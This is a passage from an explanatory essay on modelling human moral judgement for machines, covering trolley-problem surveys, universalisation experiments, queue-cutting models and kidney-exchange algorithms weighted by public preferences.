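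That gap may be partly a product of the sample. People chose to visit the website, and about a third of them were young, college-educated men. Other recent data put acceptance of the sacrifice in Footbridge-type cases at about 45% to 60% among people born after 1990, and lower among older people. A representative sample might therefore look more like the philosophers. (Philosophers' answers aren't a perfectly steady benchmark either, since they depend somewhat on the order in which the cases come up.)

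Philosophers' opinions also don't always match the verdicts of their theories. In the PhilPapers Survey, 31% leaned towards consequentialism, but only 22% would push the man off the footbridge. Even if everyone who would push is a consequentialist, more than a quarter of the consequentialists gave some other answer. Some may be rule consequentialists, and others may find the verdict too hard to accept.

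The theories themselves do only moderately well. A simple utilitarian acts in all three cases, which matches the majority each time, but only barely in Footbridge. The doctrine of double effect, a traditional deontological principle, is stricter about harm that someone uses as a means than about harm that is a side effect. It can permit Switch and forbid Footbridge. But in Loop the worker's body is what saves the five, so the doctrine seems to forbid acting there too, and 72% of the public would act. (Some people think that the death in Loop is merely foreseen, which would rescue the doctrine.)

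The most widely shared result is the order of the three cases. In all 42 countries, people were most willing to act in Switch and least willing in Footbridge. Neither utilitarianism nor the doctrine of double effect produces that order, because each gives only a yes or a no. Overall willingness varied a good deal, so whether a judgement counts as widely shared depends a great deal on who is answering. Americans were much more willing than people in China or Japan, and willingness was higher in countries where it is easier to make new friends and leave old ones (a correlation of 0.64 for Footbridge). One possible explanation is that people who endorse the sacrifice seem less trustworthy to others, which matters more where friends are hard to replace.

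Trolley cases probably make moral theories look less human-like than they are, because philosophers use such cases to show where the theories disagree. Levine and colleagues credit Parfit with observing that the three families of theories agree far more often than they disagree. All three condemn robbing a neighbour or leaving a baby in a hot car, as does nearly everyone. The extent of the agreement is hard to quantify because nobody has a representative sample of moral questions, but the theories surely capture many shared judgements.

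### Theories that reject common verdicts

Some theorists reject judgements that most people hold firmly. Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) describe the usual pattern of moral concern as a set of circles, with close family and friends at the centre, followed by acquaintances, outgroups, and then animals and nature. The philosopher Peter Singer thinks this pattern is badly wrong.

In 1972 Singer asked readers to imagine walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Nearly everyone agrees that they ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer explained this with a principle: if people can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance, they ought to do it. The principle doesn't mention distance, which Singer argued makes no moral difference. On this view, people in rich countries should give away far more than almost any of them do, because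 a child who will die of hunger abroad has the same claim to help as the one in the pond.

So Singer's argument starts from one common human intuition, about the pond, and uses it to overturn another, about strangers far away. He argues similarly about animals, holding that equal suffering deserves equal consideration whatever the species. Philosophers seem to have moved some way towards him on whether to eat animals. In the PhilPapers Survey, 48% thought it permissible to eat both meat and other animal products in ordinary circumstances, while 26% favoured vegetarianism and 18% veganism.

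Kant's best-known departure from common moral judgement is his ban on lying. In a 1797 essay, he defended it even for the case of a murderer who comes to the door looking for his victim. Many of Kant's admirers have looked for a reading of his theory that permits the lie. They keep the common verdict and adjust the theory, whereas Singer kept the principle and gave up the common verdict. Whether a theory's verdicts end up human-like depends on whether its defenders give up the principle or the intuition when the two conflict.

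### Whether deontology rationalises emotion

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist and philosopher, has argued that deontology, one of the three families, is human-like in a way that counts against it. According to *Deontology Defended* (Heinzelmann, 2018), which disputes his view, Greene claims that deontological judgements come from certain emotions and not from reason, and that deontological theory merely rationalises those emotions. Greene thinks this favours utilitarianism. His evidence includes brain scans in which deontological answers went with activity in areas associated with emotion, and utilitarian answers with activity in areas associated with controlled reasoning.

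People rationalise some of their moral judgements. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which Jonathan Haidt used a story about a brother and sister who commit incest and take extraordinary precautions against pregnancy. Participants said the incest was wrong because a child might have birth defects. When reminded of the precautions, they didn't change their minds, and some said they didn't know why it was wrong but that it just was.

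It is less clear that deontological judgements in general are like this. *Moral Judgment and Deontology* (May, 2014) reviews experiments suggesting that ordinary people often reason tacitly by deontological rules, though perhaps not by the traditional doctrine of double effect. The trolley figures give some support to both views. Nobody uses force on anyone in Switch or Loop, so a horror of physical violence can't explain why fewer people would act in Loop, but the fact that the worker's death is a means might. However, the drop from Switch to Loop is only nine points, while the drop from Loop to Footbridge, where the man has to push somebody, is twenty-one. Emotion could well account for much of the larger drop.

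Fast or unconscious judgements can also be rational, since people do simple arithmetic that way. If Levine and colleagues are right, a strong reaction against some kind of act may even store the result of many earlier agreements about it. Utilitarians can establish by reasoning that five deaths are more than one, but their conviction that deaths matter may owe as much to feeling as anything in Kant. Kant's verdict that it is wrong to lie to the murderer at the door is also awkward for Greene, because a theory made to rationalise people's feelings would presumably have allowed the lie.

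If Greene is nevertheless right, deontology is more human-like than its rivals, at least in its origin, and deserves less trust for that reason.

### Close in structure, far away in verdict

A simple welfare-based model of human judgement gives each option a score,

*V* = Σ *w<sub>i</sub>* *u<sub>i</sub>*,

where *u<sub>i</sub>* is what person *i* gains or loses and *w<sub>i</sub>* is how much that person counts. The weights are high for family and low for strangers. A utilitarian who counts everybody equally uses the same formula with every weight set to 1.

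Suppose a mother can buy a present that gives her son 1 unit of welfare or pay for medicine that gives a stranger abroad 20, and that the model gives her son a weight of 1 and the stranger 0.02. The present scores 1 and the medicine 0.4, so the model recommends the present. If we correct the model by weighting them equally, the medicine scores 20, and the model will recommend similar aid over most of what she buys for the rest of her life. This correction changes only one line of code, but hardly anyone would recognise the result as their own morality.

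The remaining case for the premise is therefore mostly practical. A good model of human judgement will already contain forecasts of welfare, rules about kinds of act, and guesses about what other people would accept, and every family of theory can use some of these. It will also give acceptable answers in the great many cases where the theories agree. Where they disagree, the amount of correction depends on the standard used to correct the model. A deontologist who treats firm intuitions as nearly fixed would change little, while Singer would change a great deal. Closeness to human judgement can't be the reason for choosing a standard, because a team that chose on that basis would be assuming from the start that people are mostly right.

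## Models of how people reach a moral judgement

To model human moral judgement, researchers can collect a large number of verdicts and look for weights that reproduce them, or they can try to work out the steps people go through and copy those. Copying the steps is harder, but the resulting model should handle new cases better, which is what Awad and colleagues wanted for emergencies without close precedents. Designers can also correct one step of such a model without changing the others.

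### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Many people feel obliged to vote, although a single vote almost never changes a national election. Staying at home harms nobody, is usually legal and doesn't arouse much emotion, so theories of judgement that are based on outcomes, rules or feelings have trouble explaining the obligation. When asked about it, people say "Imagine what would happen if everybody did that!", and *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2020) takes this answer seriously.

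If people judged an act by what would happen if everyone literally did it, they would condemn too much. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but there is nothing wrong with being a dentist. Levine and colleagues therefore think that people ask what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and very few people want to, so becoming one passes this test.

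The number of people who want to do the act now matters, and the process has three steps:

1. Count the people who would do the act if they felt free to. Call this number *n*.
2. Compare how well things would go if all *n* of them did it, *U*(*n*), with how well things would go if nobody did, *U*(0).
3. Turn the difference into a probability that someone will judge the act acceptable. The worse things would go, the lower the probability.

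The formula for the last step is

*P*(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>*x*</sup>), where *x* = *τ*[*U*(0) − *U*(*n*)] + *β*.

The number *τ* sets how strongly the difference in outcomes affects the verdict, and *β* sets how strict people are when there is no difference, with a lower *β* meaning they are more lenient.

Universalisation makes its most distinctive predictions in what Levine and colleagues call threshold problems, where an act is harmless if a few people do it and harmful to everyone if many do. A single robbery, by contrast, does harm on its own, so people can see why it is wrong without imagining many others doing the same.

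### The fishing experiments

The main experiment uses a story in which twenty people on holiday are fishing in a lake when a powerful new hook comes on the market. The fish will be fine if fewer than three people use it, but the population will collapse by the end of the summer if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and asks each of the others about it. In one version, none of them is interested. In the other, all nineteen would like to catch more fish but have decided against the hook because they worry about the lake. In both versions, John knows he would be the only person using it.

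About 600 participants each judged one of the two versions. When nobody else was interested, 76% found it acceptable for John to use the hook, compared with 44% when everybody was interested.

In the formula, let the lake in its present state be worth 0 and a collapse −1, ignore the few extra fish John would catch alone, and set *τ* to 1.39 and *β* to −1.15. If only John is interested, *U*(0) − *U*(1) is 0, so *x* is −1.15 and *P* is 0.76. If all twenty are interested, *U*(0) − *U*(20) is 1, so *x* is 0.24 and *P* is 0.44. Because two adjustable numbers can reproduce any two percentages, this match isn't evidence for the formula. The evidence comes from changing the story and seeing whether the verdicts change as the formula predicts.

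Levine and colleagues did this to rule out several other explanations. Someone who considered only the effect of John's hook should give the same verdict in both versions, because one hook never harms the fish. A pessimist who suspects that the others will give in and use the hook too has no reason to object to John using it, because if nineteen people use it, the fish are doomed whatever he does.

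The other fishermen's restraint might also have made participants think there was a norm against the hook. To test this, Levine and colleagues wrote a version in which everybody avoids the hook out of loyalty to traditional methods, and varied only whether heavy use would destroy the fish. When it would, 51% of participants accepted John's using the hook, compared with 93% when no amount of use could do any harm. The norm was the same in both cases, so it can't account for the difference.

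Another experiment tested whose interests people consider. John now runs a tour boat on the lake and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. He doesn't fish, so he would lose nothing. When the fishermen weren't interested in using the oil, 71% of participants accepted his using it, compared with 42% when they were. Participants seem to have counted the interests of everyone who used the lake. A Kantian test that asked only whether John's plan would defeat itself if everyone adopted it would let him use the oil.

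These averages hide large differences between people. In a more detailed experiment, each participant judged John six times, with the number of other interested people ranging from none to nineteen. For some participants the fish began to suffer after four hooks and died out at seven, and for others the range was ten to thirteen. 55% found John's act acceptable every time and 18% found it unacceptable every time. Only 27% changed their verdict, and their approval fell most sharply around the threshold in their own version. The formula fitted these participants well, but they were the only ones Levine and colleagues fitted it to. (Half of the 700 people they recruited had already dropped out of the analysis for failing control questions. Across the experiments, these included whether participants accepted that nobody else would use the hook.)

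There is good evidence that some people universalise, but the same evidence suggests that most people in this experiment didn't. The average verdict of 44% combines the verdicts of people who think about John in different ways, so it doesn't describe how a typical person thinks about him. A designer who wants to copy human moral judgement has to decide which of these ways of thinking to copy.

Levine and colleagues also told stories like these to 191 children aged four to eleven on Boston Common. In one, Jimmy wants to take a rock for his collection from a path that the children in the story like to walk home on. Either he is the only child who wants a rock, or all of them do but have left the rocks alone to keep the path intact. The children in the study were more likely to say that taking a rock was okay if only Jimmy wanted one, and there was no sign that this depended on their age. Adults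 showed the same pattern. Lawrence Kohlberg, who studied moral development, had thought that people rarely reason this way without training in philosophy.

The effect in children was small. Most children heard both versions, and of these, 79% gave the same answer to each, 14% switched in the direction the theory predicts, and 6% switched in the opposite direction. Levine and colleagues advise caution, partly because they ran fewer comprehension checks with children than with adults.

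### When people allow queue-cutting

The fishing stories give participants all the numbers they need, but people also seem to know when to break everyday rules without being given numbers. Someone who has dropped a spoon at a deli can probably ask for another without queuing again. A customer who wants tap water can probably skip the queue too, but one who wants to buy a soda can't, even if serving it takes no longer.

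Awad and colleagues studied such exceptions with 25 short scenarios. They recruited 407 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the 301 who passed an attention check. Each participant read about people trying to cut in line in one of three places: a deli (12 scenarios), a bathroom (7) or airport security (6). Their reasons for cutting ranged from urgently needing sugar because of diabetes to having a flight in three hours.

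Participants answered yes or no to whether cutting in line was acceptable. They also rated how it would affect the first, middle and last person in line, everyone in line combined, and the person cutting. They rated how much better or worse off people would be if everyone in this situation cut in line (universalisation), and how likely the scenario was to happen on any given day. Half of the participants rated the scenarios before judging them and half afterwards, which made no detectable difference to their verdicts.

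Awad and colleagues found that the acceptability of cutting in line varied gradually, with some kinds of cutting acceptable to more people than others. If people followed the rule "no cutting", they would have called every case unacceptable. If they followed a rule with one exception, for people who don't want the main service, such as someone at the deli who only needs a spoon, the scenarios would have divided clearly into acceptable and unacceptable ones.

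They take this as a sign that people weren't using a simple rule. That may be right, but each person could only say yes or no, so only the share of people who said yes could vary by degree. A group of people using different simple rules could produce the same range.

Participants were less likely to accept cutting when they thought it would leave others worse off, and their answers to the universalisation question correlated most strongly with their verdicts. This fits the fishing results, but a correlation can't show whether the answers or the verdicts came first. People who already approve of cutting in some case may be more optimistic about what would happen if everyone did it.

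Awad and colleagues found no effect of the cutter's own benefit on participants' verdicts and concluded that participants generally considered only the burden on others. But ratings of this benefit also didn't vary detectably with the reason for cutting. A diabetic who urgently needs sugar surely gains more from skipping the queue than somebody who wants a soda, so the question may not have measured need. It would be a mistake to build a machine that ignored need because of this result.

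### From ratings to a verdict

To turn the queue data into something a machine could run, Awad and colleagues started from an existing tool, the conditional preference network (CP-net). It records preferences that depend on something else, such as preferring red wine to white if the meal includes meat. In one of their examples, a man never lets anyone cut in front of him at an airport. Elsewhere, he lets people in if he is on time but not if he is late. In a CP-net, arrows run from the place and from his punctuality to his decision, and a small table lists what he prefers for each combination.

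A CP-net has only one kind of variable, for things people have preferences about. It has no separate place for the facts of the situation, which nobody in the queue chooses, or for estimates of what will happen. Awad and colleagues therefore extended it to what they call a SEP-net, with three kinds of variable:

- *Scenario variables* describe the situation, such as the place and the reason for cutting.
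- *Evaluation variables* hold estimates of the consequences, such as the effect on the last person in the queue.
- *Preference variables* hold the verdict. The queue study has just one, for whether cutting is acceptable.

Most of the arrows run from the scenario to the evaluations and from the evaluations to the verdict. Awad and colleagues see this route as slow, deliberate thinking. They also drew an arrow straight from the place to the verdict to represent quick, rule-like thinking, because verdicts at the airport differed from those at the deli and the bathroom. (The three places also came with different reasons for cutting, so the difference may not be due to the place itself.)

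Take the customer who dropped his spoon, and suppose we want to predict whether a participant called Maria will let him skip the queue. The scenario variables are "deli" and "spoon". The evaluation variables are Maria's own ratings. For each of them, the simpler version of the SEP-net finds earlier participants who gave a similar rating to the same scenario and looks up what most of them decided. With invented numbers, this might give:

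| Evaluation variable | Maria's rating | Verdict of most people with similar ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the queue combined | −2 | Yes |
| First person in the queue | −10 | No |
| Middle person | −3 | Yes |
| Last person | −2 | Yes |
| If everyone in this situation cut | −5 | Yes |
| Likelihood of the scenario (0 to 100) | 70 | No |

Four of the six votes are yes, so the model predicts that Maria will say yes too. In a three-three tie, it would predict the most common verdict at the deli. The model doesn't count the cutter's benefit, because that had no detectable effect.

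This version correctly predicted 78.7% of the answers in held-out test data. It was more accurate than several standard machine-learning methods and as accurate as XGBoost, a widely used one, although Awad and colleagues write in a 2025 summary that their model outperforms standard methods. The model's main advantages are that it trains faster and that people can read it, so anybody who thinks the last person in the queue deserves two votes can see where to make the change.

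The test was also easier than the one a moral machine would face. The SEP-net used each participant's own ratings as inputs, and it had been trained on other people's judgements of the same scenario. For a new reason, such as a customer having left a child alone in the car, there would be no earlier verdicts to use, so the model would need new data or a more general way to get from ratings to verdicts.

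### Simulating the whole queue

Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, found a way to calculate what would happen if everyone cut in line, without asking people. They built a simple video game in which eight characters queue for water and carry it back to buckets. No two characters can stand on the same square, so they get in each other's way. The 39 maps differ in how many water sources there are, where they are, and how easy they are to reach. In each map, one character leaves the queue and heads straight for the water. One group of participants judged how acceptable this was, on a scale from −50 to 50.

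For each map, the researchers also simulated all eight characters leaving the queue and taking the shortest available path. Their main measure of universalisability is

(total time if everyone queues − total time if everyone leaves) / time the last person takes if everyone queues,

averaged over five simulations. If queuing takes the eight characters 400 steps in total, a free-for-all takes 480, and the last person in an orderly queue needs 80, the score is (400 − 480) / 80 = −1. A negative score means that everyone's leaving would make things worse overall.

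One map shows why the simulation is useful. The only well is at the end of a narrow path, and one character jumps the queue. This makes the group slightly faster and the finishing times more equal, and it does the others very little harm. Participants still thought it was wrong. In the simulation, everyone did badly when they all headed for the path at once.

Kwon and colleagues then predicted the average verdict on each map from universalisability and four measures of the actual effects of the one character's act. The predictions correlated at 0.89 with people's judgements, and at 0.84 without universalisability. Both figures come from the maps used to fit the model, so they would probably be lower for new maps. Universalisability significantly predicted the verdicts of 64% of participants. In the fishing study, 27% of participants gave verdicts that varied, but the methods are too different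 to compare the two percentages directly. No participant condemned every case of leaving the queue, which makes it less likely that the graded verdicts in the deli study came from a mixture of people with rigid rules.

A second group estimated how things would go if everyone felt free to leave. Their answers correlated with the simulation at 0.84, but they also depended on how things had gone for the one character who left, even when the map was the same. That looks like a mistake in carrying out the process. A machine could avoid it by keeping the human question, "What if everyone felt free to do that?", and answering it by simulation. But the simulation has faults too. For example, its characters mostly can't see a collision coming and step aside, as real people often can.

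Nearly all of this evidence comes from English speakers in the United States. *How universal is universalization?* reports a similar video-game experiment with 2,652 participants in 20 countries. Universalisation played an important role in people's judgements in every country, though its influence varied.

### Imagined agreements

People can also decide whether to break a rule by imagining what the others involved would say. Suppose a company requires weekly reports by five o'clock on Friday, and an employee has spent all day helping her supervisor with an emergency. She can probably hand hers in late, because the supervisor would agree if she asked. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024) call this virtual bargaining in *When rules are over-ruled*.

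They took the idea from research on games in which two players have to coordinate without talking. If both choose A, the first player gets 10 and the second gets 9. If both choose B, they get 1 and 11. If they choose differently, they get nothing. Neither player would gain by switching alone from A-A or from B-B, so that test can't tell them which to aim for. But both can see that the first player would never agree to B, so they choose A. (A also has the larger total here, but Levine and colleagues point to other games in which people don't simply choose the largest total.)

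Levine and colleagues tested virtual bargaining on moral questions using cases too strange for participants to have a ready answer. In one, a stranger offers Hank a million dollars to paint Hank's neighbour's house blue. Painting other people's houses breaks an obvious rule, but a million dollars could change what the neighbour would agree to. Levine and colleagues report that neither traditional rule-based nor outcome-based accounts explain people's judgements about such cases.

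Virtual bargaining may be what people are doing when they universalise, or it may be a separate process. The fishing experiments couldn't distinguish between these possibilities. The difference would matter to a designer because a bargain, unlike a sum of everyone's welfare, depends on what each party has to offer.

More recently, *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026) tries to represent the bargaining as an exchange of competing reasons, drawing on Scanlon's test of whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. Its intended uses include social robots and chatbots. This approach suits a machine that has to explain itself better than the universalisation formula does, because it gives reasons a person can dispute, such as "Your neighbour would object because it is his house", instead of a probability such as 0.44.

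### Rules, intentions and learning

John Mikhail, a legal scholar at Georgetown University who co-wrote *Computational ethics*, compares moral judgement to grammar. Most speakers can tell that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and Mikhail thinks people apply moral rules in much the same way. In *Elements of Moral Cognition* (2011), he suggests that people first convert a story into a structured description of what caused what, which effects were good or bad, and which of them the agent wanted as an end, used as a means or merely foresaw. They then apply a few rules to it, including a ban on deliberate battery and a version of the doctrine of double effect. Like the traditional doctrine, the model can separate Switch from Footbridge but has trouble with Loop.

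Stories often don't state what the agent intended, so people have to infer it. *Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how they might do this by comparing what happened with what could have happened. Roughly, the test is whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the act caused no death. In Switch, the man would divert the trolley even if the side track were empty, so he doesn't intend the death. In Loop, the five would still die if the side track were empty, so he has no reason to divert the trolley unless it hits the worker, which implies that he intends the death. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used the model to explain people's judgements about both intention and permissibility in old and new trolley cases.

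None of this explains where people get their moral views. *Learning a commonsense moral theory* (Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2017) addressed one part of this by modelling how a child learns the weight that a community gives to different people's welfare. The child sees only a few choices, and people don't always act on their values, so the model uses Bayesian inference. It starts with several hypotheses and shifts belief towards those that make the observed choices more likely.

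Suppose a girl thinks it equally likely that her community treats everyone the same and that it strongly favours relatives. She then sees a man rescue two strangers instead of his cousin. If somebody who treats everyone the same would do this 80% of the time and somebody who favours relatives 10% of the time, her confidence that the community treats everyone the same rises from 50% to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1), or 89%. Seeing a second person make the same kind of choice raises it to 98%. She can learn this quickly because she assumes that members of a community have similar values, which also lets her predict how people she has never met will behave.

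In Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum's model, children copy other people's values but also adjust their own to fit their attachments and feelings, which is one way the model accounts for moral change between generations. A learner who only copied would learn a slaveholding community's weights just as well as any other community's.

### Where the models break down

Most of the evidence comes from scenarios about lakes, queues and trolleys, and a process that works there may not work elsewhere. Levine and colleagues found this when they asked participants to explain why various acts were wrong. Participants endorsed the explanation that things would go badly if everyone did it in 77% of responses about threshold problems such as overfishing, but in only 29% of responses about unfair acts such as refusing to share. A machine with several processes would therefore need a way to choose between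 them, and nobody has a satisfactory model of how people choose. Resource-rational contractualism explains the choice partly by how much thinking each process requires. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026), a commentary on the theory, argues that computing capacity alone doesn't determine which process people use.

The models also depend on somebody describing the case in the right terms. Universalising John's act could mean imagining that everyone may use the hook, that everyone may use it on 17 July, or that everyone named John may use it. If he is the only John at the lake, the last of these is harmless, so the formula will class his act as acceptable. People can see that this is cheating, but the formula has no step that rules it out. In the experiments, the researchers chose the description, and in the fishing stories they also supplied the threshold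 and the number of people interested.

Language models could extract the features of a case automatically, as they do in a 2023 paper by Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine listed in Sydney Levine's *Publications*. This would let the formula run on ordinary stories. But the verdict can depend entirely on how the case is described, so the most important step would then happen in the language model, which is the hardest part of the system to inspect.

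Even a model that accurately describes moral judgement only predicts what people will say. Levine and colleagues suggest that universalisation might be a good process because it picks out rules that everyone would have reason to accept. That argument is normative and needs a normative defence. The 55% who always let John use the hook could reply that he harms nobody.

This can matter a lot in the kidney program, because its waiting list is a kind of queue. If every patient with a friend on the hospital staff felt free to ask to move up the list, the hospital would carry out just as many transplants, and any patient who moved up would push others down. Total waiting time would stay the same, at least if every transplant takes equally long to arrange. A universalisation test based only on total waiting time would therefore allow such requests.

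A test that added up only the losses of those who ended up worse off would not allow it. Kwon and colleagues tried both versions on their 39 maps. The version that used the total had a correlation of 0.891 with people's judgements, and the version that used only the losses had 0.886. They predict people's judgements about queues almost equally well, so the hospital would need another reason to choose between them.

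## Models fitted to people's moral choices

The hospital could also model people's judgements without knowing how they reach them, by estimating how much weight they give to each feature of a patient when they choose. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) took this approach from a first survey to a working algorithm in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*.

### How a kidney exchange works

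Many people who need a kidney have a friend or relative who is willing to give one but isn't a medical match. A kidney exchange arranges swaps between such pairs, so that each donor gives to the other pair's patient. Suppose Ana has blood type A and her donor has type B, while Ben and Bill have type B and their donors have type A. Ana can swap with Ben or Bill but not both, because her donor is giving only one kidney. Either swap produces two transplants and leaves one of the men without one.

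Swaps can involve three or more pairs, and surgeons do all the operations at the same time so that no donor can back out once their own patient has a kidney. Exchanges use algorithms because people can't work out the best combination in a large pool by themselves. An algorithm that only maximises the number of transplants still chooses between Ben and Bill, and its choice depends on details of the software. Most real exchanges add weights that favour some patients. Freedman and colleagues criticise committees for often setting these weights ad hoc, in ways that outsiders can't easily see.

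### Choosing the features

They first asked 100 people on Mechanical Turk to name four features of patients that an allocation policy morally ought to take into account and four that it ought not to. People named age 80 times as something that should count and 10 times as something that shouldn't. For health problems that people are thought to control, such as those due to diet or drug use, the counts were 53 and 5, and for other health problems they were 44 and 9. Support then fell sharply, to 18 mentions for having dependants and 9 for a criminal record, so the researchers kept only the top three features.

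The counts partly reflect which features people happened to think of. The instructions used age as an example, which probably raised its total, and more people might have said that a criminal record should count if asked directly. Still, this step let the public rule out features such as race before anyone estimated weights.

Each of the three features then got two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had drunk either one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before being diagnosed, and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight possible patients and 28 pairs. Each of 289 new participants judged all 28 pairs, choosing who should get the only available kidney, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

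### From choices to scores

To turn the comparisons into weights, Freedman and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, which treats each comparison as a contest between two players. Every patient *i* has a score *p<sub>i</sub>*, and the probability that a participant chooses patient *i* over patient *j* is

*P*(*i* over *j*) = *p<sub>i</sub>* / (*p<sub>i</sub>* + *p<sub>j</sub>*).

Nobody observes the scores. A computer searches for the ones that best fit the choices people made. In an example from the paper, 100 people compare each pair among three patients. They choose *a* over *b* 63 times, *a* over *c* 72 times, and *b* over *c* 58 times. If we set *a*'s score to 1.00, the best fit for *b* is 0.57 and for *c* is 0.40. The model then predicts 64, 71 and 59, which is close but not exact, because two adjustable scores have to account for three percentages. (Only ratios matter, so doubling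 all the scores would change nothing.)

The real survey produced these results:

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer in remission | Comparisons won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | light | no | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | light | yes | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | heavy | no | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | light | no | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | heavy | yes | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | light | yes | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | heavy | no | 24% | 0.011 |
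| 70 | heavy | yes | 6% | 0.003 |

Comparing rows that differ in only one feature shows how much each feature counted. Being 30 instead of 70 multiplies a patient's score by between 9 and 14, drinking rarely instead of heavily multiplies it by between 6 and 10, and not having had cancer multiplies it by about 3 or 4. Age mattered most, but the other two features together could outweigh it, since a 70-year-old who rarely drank and had not had cancer scored higher than a 30-year-old heavy drinker who had.

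The scores reflect how reliably people choose one patient over another, not how much they think the choice matters. Freedman and colleagues warn against reading them as measures of moral importance, as if saving the first patient mattered about four times as much as saving the second. If everyone gave the kidney to whichever patient would live a day longer, the model would put an enormous gap between the two patients' scores, though hardly anyone thinks a day matters that much.

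### Using the scores only to break ties

The survey never asked whether one young, healthy patient should come before two older ones, so the researchers didn't let the scores settle such questions. Their program works in two stages:

1. Ignore the scores and find the largest possible number of transplants, *Q*.
2. Among all sets of swaps that produce at least *Q* transplants, choose the set whose recipients have the highest total score.

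Freedman and colleagues describe their method as a hybrid of top-down and bottom-up approaches. The designers set the rule that saving more people comes first, and the public's choices only break ties. A swap that saves three people therefore always beats one that saves two, whoever the patients are.

In twenty simulations of an exchange that ran matching daily for five years, the program matched about 62% of pairs, the same as a program that ignored the scores. The totals could have differed, because which patients get a kidney today affects which swaps are possible tomorrow. But the program matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one, while the program without scores matched patients with all eight profiles at about the same rate.

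Nearly all of this difference was among pairs in which the patient has blood type O, the donor has type AB, or both. Type O patients can accept a kidney only from type O donors, and type AB donors can give only to type AB patients, so these pairs are the hardest to match. Other pairs did about equally well under both programs. How the program breaks ties could decide whether a 70-year-old with type O blood ever gets a kidney.

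The exact scores mattered very little. When the researchers replaced them with weights that fell in equal steps from 1 to 0.993, keeping the same order, the program matched each profile in almost the same proportions. The two sets of weights can lead to different choices. If the choice is between saving the first and last patients in the table or saving the second and third, the first and last have the higher total under the original scores (1.003 against 0.339), but the second and third have the higher total under the evenly spaced weights (1.997 against 1.993). Such choices evidently had little effect in the simulation. This is reassuring because the order is the part of the result that the survey supports best.

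Freedman and colleagues don't recommend using their weights in a real hospital. Their participants may not have been representative, the study covered only two patient ages, and anyone making these decisions should know the prognosis for skin cancer in remission. Correcting the public's choices for such missing knowledge is a separate task. The study does establish that no technical obstacle prevents a hospital from running its kidney program on the public's moral choices.

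### What an average hides

The scores in the table describe the 289 participants as a group, and may not describe any one of them. Scores of 1.000 and 0.236 imply that participants would choose the second patient over the first about one time in five, but the program favours the first in every tie between the two. The last patient in the table is no better than any other on any of the three features, yet won 6% of comparisons. Some participants may have been careless, and others may sincerely have wanted to favour the old or the sick, but the scores don't distinguish between these groups.

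*Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (Freedman, 2020) used the same survey to estimate how the weights vary from person to person. The model assumes that people's weights for youth, light drinking and freedom from cancer follow a bell curve around the average. Whenever a new patient-donor pair joins the exchange, the program draws a set of weights at random from that curve and uses it to value the possible recipients of the donor's kidney. The draw represents the surveyed population, not the donor's own opinions. As a result, unusual views sometimes prevail, roughly as often as people hold them.

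Freedman compared the programs by where each recipient ranked under the weights drawn for that donor, from 1 for the most preferred profile to 8 for the least. The typical average rank was 3.24 with random draws, 3.66 with a single set of scores, and 4.06 with no scores. All three programs matched about 62% of patients. But the ranking test favours the program with random draws, because it chose recipients using the same weights used to grade it. The programs' effects on patients are more informative. The program with a single set of scores matched patients with the top profile almost every time, and random draws narrowed the gap between the favoured and unfavoured profiles.

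Random draws seem fair if the public has a right to a say, because every citizen then has a chance of deciding the outcome. They are harder to justify if people's judgements matter as evidence of what is right, because Bill might get the kidney only because the program drew an unusual opinion.

### People who change their answers

People usually take surveys like these only once. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same people to choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and features in a different order.

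In the larger of their two studies, which kept 52 participants, people were almost perfectly consistent about easy cases. One hard case was between these patients:

| | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life gained | 10 | 20 |
| Elderly dependants | 1 | 0 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 3 |
| Weekly hours of work after the transplant | 20 | 40 |
| Weight | underweight | obese |

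Participants chose A 53% of the time overall, and they went against their own more common answer 14% of the time. The figures for the other two controversial cases were similar. Only five of the 52 participants answered all six repeated cases consistently.

Haste doesn't seem to explain this. When people gave their less common answer to the case above, they took nearly 14 seconds on average, compared with 9 seconds for their usual answer. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated each participant's weights and used them to score both patients. The gap between the two scores was the best predictor of a change, with participants changing their minds more often when the gap was small.

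It is hard to estimate the weights people give to factors such as youth and health, because the most informative cases are close calls, which people are least sure about. If somebody prefers a healthy 30-year-old to a sick 70-year-old, we learn nothing about how they would trade youth against health. We learn this from cases where the two conflict.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions made the same prediction for 80% of pairs on average, and models of two different people did so for 73%. Some of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from fitting each model to so few answers. When the researchers generated the answers from a fixed rule, models from different sessions still made the same prediction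 for only 89% of pairs. People's inconsistency therefore accounts for at most about nine of the 20 percentage points of disagreement, and perhaps less if real people's rules are harder to learn than the artificial one.

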